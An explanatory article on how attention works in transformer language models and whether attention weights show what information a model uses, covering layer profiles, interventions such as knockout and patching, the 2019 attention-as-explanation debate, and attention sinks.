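# Attention across the layers of language models, and whether it shows what information they use

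## How attention moves information, and what a layer profile measures

Attention moves information from one word of a text to another inside a language model. The model processes the text in a series of layers. At each layer, for each word, it assigns every earlier word a weight between 0 and 1, which scales what it copies from that earlier word. Researchers can record these weights and plot them layer by layer. If the weight on a person's name peaks at a certain layer, for example, many infer that the model takes in the name at that layer.

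This way of reading attention is as old as the transformer, the design that most language models now follow. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a faster and better translation system, and mentioned as a side benefit that attention might make models easier to interpret. They printed examples in which the weights seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. Whether the weights show what information a model uses is a separate question, which researchers have tested mostly by interfering with the model and watching the output. To follow those tests, readers need to know what the weights multiply and how a few thousand of them are combined into one curve.

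### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model operates on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). How a word is split depends partly on spacing. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space precedes it and two, "R" and "alph", when none does. Names also differ in how many tokens they fill. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), He, Liu and colleagues tested 50 names that fill one token, such as "Einstein", and 50 that fill two, such as "Emily Dickinson". The tokens that name a person, place or thing are called entity tokens, and a figure for "attention to the name" is normally a total over all of them.

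The model predicts the next token by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picking one. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The model makes this prediction at the last position, the final token of the prompt, so any information the answer requires has to reach that position.

For each token the model keeps a running vector, a list of numbers whose length goes from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts out as a fixed code for the token, and each layer adds to it twice. Leaving out some technical detail, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, do, one can write the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

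$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \text{attn}_i^{\ell} + \text{ffn}_i^{\ell}$$

where $\text{attn}$ is the output of the layer's attention and $\text{ffn}$ the output of a feed-forward network. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector the residual stream. A layer can only add to it, so what an early layer put there stays until some later layer adds the opposite.

The feed-forward network works on each position separately, and attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Geva and colleagues conclude that any critical information from elsewhere in the prompt must have travelled through attention, which is a good reason to study it. But by the middle of the model, twenty or so layers have added to the vector at the position of "Einstein", so it contains more than the word itself, and the vectors at later positions may already contain something about Einstein.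 Attention weights are assigned to positions, so they don't show what information each position holds by then.

### What one attention head computes

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. The models of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer. Qwen3-8B, the open model that He and colleagues studied, has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers, or 1,152 in total. Each head uses its own learned matrices to turn the vector at each position into three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value.

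Queries and keys determine the weights. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a matching score, large when the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ point the same way. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, because dot products vary more when vectors have more entries (for random entries of variance 1, the variance of the dot product is $d$), and very large scores make training difficult. The softmax then turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sum stops at $i$ because a position may only attend to itself and to earlier positions.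 In practice, the program sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The same method can be used to cut chosen connections, as described below.

The values determine what the head copies. Its output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The output matrix $W_O$ then maps this sum back to the dimension of the residual stream, and the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the stream at position $i$.

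Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves are separable. One pair of matrices (queries and keys) determines where the head copies from, and another (values and output) determines what it copies and in what form. A weight of 0.9 on "Einstein" therefore doesn't show whether the head transfers the person's identity or only the fact that a singular noun stood there. The second is a real possibility, since Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

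In every head, a position's attention weights sum to 1, so the weight on a name can fall because another token's score rose, even if the name's own score stays the same. The fixed sum also means that a head cannot attend to nothing. Much of the surplus weight goes to an attention sink, usually the first token, regardless of its meaning.

### From weights to a layer profile

A prompt of 100 tokens gives Qwen3-8B 115,200 attention weights at the last position alone. To get a curve out of this, researchers pool. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, set out a typical recipe. Take the weights of the last position in layer $\ell$ and average them over the heads; call the average weight on position $j$ $\bar{a}_j^{\ell}$. The attention mass on a group of tokens $S$ is then

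$$M_S^{\ell} = \sum_{j \in S} \bar{a}_j^{\ell}$$

The layer profile of the group is this number for every layer, from the first to the last.

Mass favours large groups. If the weights were perfectly even, half the tokens would receive half the mass without anything in the model singling them out. Jun and colleagues correct for this with lift, the mass divided by the group's share of all $T$ tokens:

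$$\text{Lift}_S^{\ell} = \frac{M_S^{\ell}}{|S|/T}$$

A lift of 1 is what even weights would give.

Suppose a prompt of 100 tokens contains a two-token name, and the last position gives the name an attention mass of 0.02 in an early layer, 0.12 in a middle layer and 0.04 in a late one. The name makes up 0.02 of the tokens, and dividing each mass by that share gives lifts of 1, 6 and 2. The early layer gives the name an even share of attention. The middle layer strongly favours the name, giving it six times an even share, but 88% of the attention in that layer still goes to other tokens.

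Within one prompt, lift divides the mass at every layer by the same number, so the profile keeps its shape and peaks at the same layers. Lift does change comparisons between groups or between prompts. A 50-token passage with a mass of 0.6 has five times the mass of the name at its peak, but a lift of only 1.2. The maximum possible lift also differs, at 50 for the name and 2 for the passage.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measured attention from certain marker tokens, each with a name and a description in the prompt. The tokens of a marker's own name and description made up 2.5% of the positions it could attend to. In six layers scattered between the 5th and the 20th, the name tokens alone received an average of 12.3% of the marker's attention, compared with 3.5% in the other layers. That is a lift of nearly 5 in those six layers, even if the name is counted as the full 2.5% of positions. The profile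 also has several peaks, which suggests that the model takes in the name more than once.

Lift can also mislead when the length of the text changes. Jun and colleagues measured it at the final layer of Qwen3-8B during role-played conversations. For well-known characters, the lift on the conversation so far fell from 3.57 after six turns to 1.78 after 24, and they take this as a sign that the model relies less on the dialogue as it goes on. But the conversation's share of the tokens grows with every turn, so its lift would fall even if its attention mass stayed the same.

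The baseline can be something other than an even spread. If a sink takes 0.6 of the attention in the example above, the remaining 99 tokens average about 0.004 each, so a name with a lift of 1 gets about two and a half times as much as an ordinary token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for this kind of reason. It excludes the sinks and divides by the head's average attention to tokens at the same distance, so that a general tendency to attend to recent tokens isn't mistaken for a response to their content.

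### Choices that change the curve

Layer profiles of the same model on the same prompt can differ, partly because researchers measure attention from different positions. The last position of the prompt is the natural choice for a one-token answer, but it covers only the first step of a longer one. In the answer "Emily Dickinson", for example, the model predicts "Dickinson" after "Emily" has been added to the text, from a position that does not exist when the prompt ends. *LayerCake* (2025) measures attention from the first token of the answer. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, average over all the positions of the answer. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) averages over every output position, which estimates how much attention a token receives from the model as a whole but gives little information about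 any single prediction.

The layer where attention peaks can depend on how the heads are combined. Suppose one head in a 32-head layer gives the name a weight of 0.9 and the other 31 give it 0.01 each, for a mean of 0.038. In another layer, all 32 heads give the name 0.04. The second layer has a slightly higher mean, but the first has a maximum more than twenty times as large. Uzunoglu and colleagues report the maximum because earlier work found retrieval from the prompt concentrated in a few specialised heads, which an average would hide. The maximum has its own bias, because among many heads one is likely to give the name a large weight for reasons unrelated to the task. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) argues that an average over all heads mixes attention to the evidence with attention that serves other functions. It therefore selects heads on one part of the data and measures them on another,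 which avoids choosing heads for the same pattern it then reports.

The choice between raw mass and lift matters most when prompts differ in length. Average raw mass across short and long prompts partly reflects prompt length, because the same total is divided among more tokens in longer prompts. None of these choices is wrong in itself, but a claim that attention to names peaks at layer 20 is incomplete without details of which attention was measured and how it was pooled.

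### What "the model uses this token" can mean

People who read layer profiles tend to say that the model "uses" a token at a certain layer. The phrase covers three claims:

- the last position attends to the token;
- information moves from the token to the last position;
- the answer depends on the token.

The attention weight settles whether a position attends. It is exactly the quantity in question, and mass and lift are summaries of it.

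Measuring how much information a head moves requires its value and output matrices as well as its attention weights. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) rewrites a head's output as a sum of terms $a_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the value and output matrices have transformed it. The paper then measures the length of each term, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06. Another token with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 4 contributes a vector of length 0.4, which is more than six times as long, but a profile of weights would rank it below the first.

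Length is still a crude measure, since a long vector can point in a direction that has no bearing on the answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a refinement called direct logit attribution. A logit is the score of a candidate next token before the model converts scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can take the term that one head copied from one position and compute how much it adds to the logit of, say, "Paris". This calculation covers only the term's direct effect on the output and misses what later layers do with it.

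To find out whether the answer depends on the token, one has to change something and run the model again, because a recording of one ordinary run doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Any one of the three claims can be true while another is false. A position may attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero, so that almost no information moves. Information may move but make no difference, because a later layer cancels it or because the same information also arrives by another path. And the answer may depend on a name that the last position hardly attends to, if a position in between has already copied information about the name.

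It is easy to assume, without noticing, that a model depends on the tokens it attends to. Even introductory accounts include this assumption in their definition of attention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, for example, describes attention as letting a model "weigh the importance" of parts of a text. Some software relies on the same assumption. To save memory, the programs H2O and SnapKV keep the tokens that have received the most attention and discard others. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that both programs implicitly assume the amount of attention a token receives tracks its causal importance.

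### Cutting, removing and replacing

Attention knockout cuts chosen connections between positions. Geva and colleagues devised it to study how models answer factual questions. They set the matching score between two positions to minus infinity, as is done to hide later tokens, in every head of several neighbouring layers. They cut nine layers at a time in GPT-2 (48 layers) and five in GPT-J (28 layers), moved this window through the model, and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer dropped. A curve of those drops can be compared with a layer profile because both have the same horizontal axis. The curve shows where critical information travels, which may not be where the model stores it.

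This form of knockout also increases attention to the remaining tokens, because the softmax redistributes the removed weight among them. If a name had 0.12 of a head's attention, removing it raises every other weight by about 14%. If it had 0.9, the other weights grow tenfold, and the answer may suffer as much from that increase as from the loss of the name. He et al. avoid this by setting the weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the head's other weights unchanged. The weights then sum to less than 1, which never happens in a normal run, so this version has a side effect too.

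Ablation removes the output of a whole component, such as a head, instead of one connection. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the model. Both methods are imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its internal states also encode that the text is English and that the sentence states a location. Ablating a component that handles any of this information can spoil the answer, and the damage alone does not show which information the component handled.

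Activation patching is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the state at one layer and position with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the patched state carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the model carries that information. The map leaves out information about language and grammar, because the two prompts share both. To trace which attribute a prompt asks for, the researcher can instead use two prompts that both name the Colosseum, one asking for its city and the other for its country.

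Researchers usually describe the results of these interventions in terms of necessity and sufficiency. He and colleagues define attention to a name within a window of layers as necessary if removing it substantially reduces the model's success at copying the name, and as sufficient if keeping it in that window alone produces substantial success. In patching, the direction of the copy determines which property is tested. Copying a state from a run on an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original state was necessary to maintain the answer, while copying a state from the normal run into the altered one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer.

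Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. In the first, a component C produces the right answer only if both A and B work. Breaking A alone ruins the answer, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone in a run where both are broken doesn't recover it, so A is not sufficient. In the second, C needs only one of the two. Restoring A is then sufficient, but A is not necessary, because C can still use B when A is broken.

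A null result is therefore weak evidence. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains patching to non-experts, gives the rule that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. In the circuit that needs both A and B, this rule wrongly excludes A. Patching every place in the model one at a time does not fix this, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that such sweeps cannot detect some kinds of interaction between places. To find out whether A and B work together, a researcher has to patch both in the same run.

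## Changing the attention weights and watching the prediction

Before 2019, many researchers highlighted the words with the highest attention weights and presented them as the reason for a model's output. Jain and Wallace tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and knew of no earlier formal test. Two more papers appeared the same year, one with similar doubts and one in reply. All three changed a model's attention weights and checked how the prediction responded.

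The models were small text classifiers, unlike today's language models. In the main design, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. Each vector can also reflect the rest of the text. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight, and the weighted sum goes to a final layer, which outputs, for example, the probability that a film review is positive. Such a model has only one set of attention weights per text, so its attention can't be compared across layers.

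### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on seven tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a review is positive or whether a hospital discharge note records diabetes. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

"Attention is not Explanation" first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes for a tiny change in the input word, with the attention weights held fixed. The deletion measure is the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. Agreement between the rankings was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the BiLSTM, the average τ across tasks and classes ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and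 from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and deletion. Gradients and deletion mostly agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as a true measure of importance, and they conceded that the many irrelevant words in a long text add noise to τ. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion. Noise also can't easily explain why the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

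Next they randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The prediction often hardly changed, even when a single word had originally held most of the weight. However, shuffling changed the prediction a lot for patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

The best-known experiment was a deliberate search for misleading weights. For each text, Jain and Wallace looked for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ that left the prediction $\hat{y}$ almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search was

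$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le \epsilon$$

with $\epsilon$ set to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts the search came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The search moved the attention to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

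They also named two complications that their critics later built on. The attention layer might never produce the weights the search found, and a text might contain several adequate explanations of the same prediction.

### Deleting the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's chosen class changed. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink in a way that never occurred in training. Attention knockout, which sets a score to minus infinity, has the same effect on the weights. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to trace how parts of a language model's reasoning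 depend on earlier parts.

Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers, in six designs, to sort questions by topic or to predict the ratings of reviews. Some of the designs attend to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. In the recurrent version, deleting the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision for only about 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Deleting another sentence at random changed the decision less often, so the weights carry some information about importance. But even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher than the random sentence's, deleting the top sentence often changed the output hardly more than deleting the random one.

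Repetition in the text can explain some of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Serrano and Smith therefore deleted items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. They repeated this with other orders, including one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. If another order changes the decision with fewer deletions, the attention order does not give the smallest set of items on which the decision depends. For each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse.

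The number of words that had to be deleted to change a decision depended heavily on how much the encoder mixed them. When a recurrent model attended to hundreds of individual words, Serrano and Smith often had to delete a large fraction of them. They needed far fewer deletions when each vector drew only on a word's near neighbours, and fewer still without an encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith inferred that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many positions. This fits the higher agreement that Jain and Wallace found with their simple encoder, and it suggests that mixing before the attention step causes much of the mismatch between attention weights and the words that affect the decision.

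### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from their search. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text. Their search shows that other weights would give the same prediction, but not that any model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that even if a model did produce them, attention provides one possible explanation, not the only one, so finding a second doesn't make the first false.

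Some of the tasks also turned out to be unsuitable for testing whether learned attention explains predictions, because models did almost as well without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the classifiers with every attention weight fixed at the same value and compared F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and balance missed cases against false alarms. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts. The drop was larger on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706.

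They then trained an adversary, a full model that had to imitate the original model's predictions on all the texts while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Its training loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. The first term measures the distance between the two predictions, the second the distance between the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Such adversaries do exist. On the IMDb film reviews, one of them reached an average JSD of 0.615 from the original weights, out of a possible 0.69, and still scored 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On diabetes, a similar divergence lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that weights are easy to manipulate, though less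 so than the text-by-text search had implied.

To test whether the adversary's weights were as good as the originals, they gave both sets to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation and had to combine the words using the given weights. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
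| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights mostly made it worse. So the original weights pick out words that are informative about the task. But this doesn't show whether the BiLSTM's own predictions depend on attention to those words. The IMDb adversary classified reviews as well as the original did, using weights that were nearly useless to a model without context. A BiLSTM evidently doesn't need to attend to the informative words, because its vectors at other positions contain information about them.

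Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between training runs. This variation makes the extreme weights found by Jain and Wallace less surprising, but it also gives readers less reason to trust the weights from any one run.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, but agreed that the existence of adversarial attention weights should make anyone looking for faithful ones cautious.

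Later work on mostly the same datasets gave attention some support. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information each vector entering the attention layer contains about the model's output. In a BiLSTM with additive attention, which scores each vector with a small neural network, the more informative vectors tended to get higher weights. This match was weaker with the dot-product scoring that transformers use. These results are weaker evidence than an intervention would give, because a vector can contain information about the output without influencing it.

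### Why different weights can give the same output

Different sets of weights can give the same weighted sum. Suppose three tokens have value vectors with the single entries 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, even though the middle token's weight is two thirds lower.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out how much freedom of this kind a real attention head has. Suppose a position attends to 200 tokens, each with a value vector of 64 entries. A change to its weights is a list of 200 numbers $\delta_j$. The head's output stays the same if

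$$\sum_{j=1}^{200} \delta_j v_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{200} \delta_j = 0$$

The first condition gives 64 equations, one for each entry of the value vectors. The second adds one more, which keeps the sum of the weights at 1. With 200 unknowns and at most 65 independent equations, at least 200 − 64 − 1 = 135 independent changes leave the output unchanged. The weights also can't be negative, but the softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions is allowed.

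The number of independent changes grows with the length of the text. At 10,000 tokens and 128 entries per value vector, the same formula gives 9,871. For a text of the same length, the number is larger in a yes/no classifier like those of Jain and Wallace, where only one output value has to stay the same. A typical IMDb review has 179 tokens, so there are 177 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter had given this freedom as a reason the search succeeded so often.

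Brunner and colleagues split attention weights into a part that cancels out when a head sums its weighted value vectors and a remainder, which they call effective attention. They tested this on BERT, a transformer from Google that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads have 64-entry value vectors, so ordinary and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens. On longer texts they diverge. BERT's ordinary attention to the marker that separates sentences peaks in the middle layers, and its attention to punctuation peaks between layers 10 and 12. Neither peak appears in effective attention. Attention can therefore peak at a layer where the extra weight doesn't change the heads' output.

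Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected, in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, that a head can't produce just any set of weights, because it has to compute them from queries and keys. The matching scores between all pairs of positions form a matrix, and when queries and keys have 64 entries, at most 64 of its rows can be independent of each other. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they generated 1,000 alternative sets of weights per review that left the output unchanged, then worked backwards to the scores each set would need. Every set needed a score matrix with more than 64 independent rows, so the head could not have produced any of them.

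Counting dimensions for the single position above shows how tight this constraint is. Its 200 weights must sum to 1, so they can vary in 199 dimensions. With the keys fixed, varying the 64-entry query can produce at most a 64-dimensional family of weights. The weights that preserve the output typically form a 135-dimensional family. Two such families normally meet only at isolated points, one of which is the weights the head actually computed.

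But the experiment doesn't prove that a head has no alternative weights. Randomly generated weights would almost never satisfy the constraint even if some suitable ones existed, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider attention weights prone to being non-unique. The objection also doesn't apply to effective attention, because part of a head's weights may cancel out in the sum even if the head could have produced only one set.

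### From classifiers to language models

The percentages from 2019 don't transfer to language models. Serrano and Smith warned that a changed decision is too coarse a measure for a model with a whole vocabulary of possible outputs, because almost any disturbance might change the top word. They also tested only the last attention layer, whose output was the only information the classifier received. In a deep language model, each head adds its output to a residual stream that holds the contributions of many others, so changing one head's weights may have even less effect, or it may have more because every later layer builds on the result.

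Mixing is also a problem in transformers, though it may be milder than in a BiLSTM. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, a token's contribution to the vector at its own position shrinks with depth but usually remains larger than any other token's.

The 2019 experiments found that attention could differ while the output stayed the same. In a language model, average attention can also be nearly the same when the outputs differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a certain word and measured attention at the point where the model either produces the word or avoids it. On the prompts where the model had the strongest tendency to produce the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention mass of 0.011 when the model produced it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages did not show why the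 model followed the instruction in some cases and not in others.

Evidence on whether attention can still identify important tokens is mixed. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that a measure including the value vectors consistently beats attention weights at finding the tokens that matter under intervention. But Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, combined the highest attention weights across layers into a score that was about as faithful as more complex methods. A well-chosen summary of attention may therefore do better than the weights of any single layer.

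*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how the dispute moved researchers from inspecting attention weights to removing whole heads. Removing a head shows whether its output matters, but not whether the model would behave differently if the head attended elsewhere.

### Adding attention to function words

A test from July 2026 came closer to that question. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context across a sentence. If these tokens do so by receiving attention, giving them more attention should help the model. To test this, they added a bonus to the matching score of every such token in every head and layer of GPT-2, two Llama 3.2 models (with 1 and 3 billion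 parameters) and OPT-1.3B, an older open model.

Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved. With the largest bonus, the average weight on the function tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama, relative increases of 16% and 24%. These increases are small for a bonus of 2, which multiplies the exponential of a token's score by 7.4. All the function tokens received the same bonus, so the effects partly cancelled out. They checked the increase only for tokens five positions back, although they report results for distances of up to about 90.

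The predicted improvement mostly did not appear. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT gained an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90, which the paper describes as a net effect of about zero. The larger Llama got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs. It also got worse most with the smallest bonus, which would be odd if extra attention were the cause.

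It is also unclear what these points measure. The paper reports them as changes in "degradation", which it defines only as the fall in attention weight with distance, not in terms of the model's predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. Their test is compatible with that conclusion but can't establish it, because the shift in attention was weak and the outcome is ambiguous.

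The paper's second argument compares how well models recall a name from one of several facts in the prompt. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials and the smaller Llama in 58.5%. Llama's attention falls more steeply with distance, so it should recall less if attention matters, but Dangal and Shakya treat the result as evidence that attention doesn't matter. Better evidence for their view is that both models recalled more as the distance grew and their attention weakened, although the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

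Inserting new commas worked better than the bonus. At a distance of 80 tokens in GPT-2, adding commas at approximate clause boundaries lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while adding random content words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya's explanation is that a new comma gives the model another position at which to compute and store something, while the bonus only increases attention to existing positions. But the random words went into random places, so part of the commas' advantage over them may come from placement.

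## Attention to the first token, and why weight is not the amount of information moved

The first token of a prompt usually receives far more attention than any other token, whatever it is. In many models it is a fixed marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own, so its high attention weight doesn't mean that the model uses much information from it. Researchers now understand fairly well why heads attend to this token so much and copy so little from it.

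### How large the sink is, and where it begins and fades

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the sink in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They cut 300 passages of English, mathematics and code to 40 tokens each, and averaged the weight on the first token over all heads and over the positions in the second half of each passage. The average across layers 4 to 11 was 0.563, more than sixteen times the share of about 0.034 that each token would get from an even spread. They left out the first three layers and the last one, where the sink is weaker.

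Larger models have sinks too. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite Qiu and colleagues' measurement of a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across all layers and 83% in one layer. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the first token gets an average weight above 0.8 in 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. They also write that the first token gets almost 80% of the attention in the largest model, but that doesn't follow from the count of heads. If 78% of heads give it more than 0.8, the average weight across all heads is only certain to exceed about 0.63.

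The layer where the sink begins can depend on the prompt. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) defines this layer as the first in which at least half of the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3. In a Qwen3 model, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others. The sink's strength also varies after it forms. In the Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues saw fewer strong sinks in the middle layers. A weaker sink leaves more attention for names and other tokens, which affects the shape of entity profiles.

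### How the first token comes to attract attention

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so a head with no good match must still put that weight on some tokens. This does the least harm when the weight goes to a token from which the head copies almost nothing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how the first token takes on this role in Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

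The first token has no earlier positions to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. Attention changes its vector in the same way in every prompt, while later tokens receive a mixture that depends on the text. In the early layers, this change pushes the first token's vector towards a particular direction.

The feed-forward network of one or two early layers then amplifies vectors that point in that direction. Its output grows with the square of how strongly a vector matches the direction, so a few entries of the first token's vector become enormous while other tokens are hardly affected. In every model that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced these enormous entries when placed first. The entries appear in layer 2 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and in layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. Since layers can only add to the residual stream, the entries remain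 until late layers add the opposite values. This happens in layer 31 of the Llama model and in the last two layers of the Qwen model.

Before each layer computes queries, keys and values, it rescales the vector at every position to a standard length. Leaving out a learned scaling factor, the step is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. Take a vector with 4,096 entries, two of them equal to 1,000 and the rest around 1. Its length is about 1,416, so the formula multiplies every entry by 64/1,416, or about 0.045. The two large entries become 45 and all the others shrink to about 0.045. An ordinary vector with entries around 1 would pass through unchanged. The rescaling has therefore reduced everything specific to this token by a factor of 22, and what remains is nearly the same vector for every possible first token.

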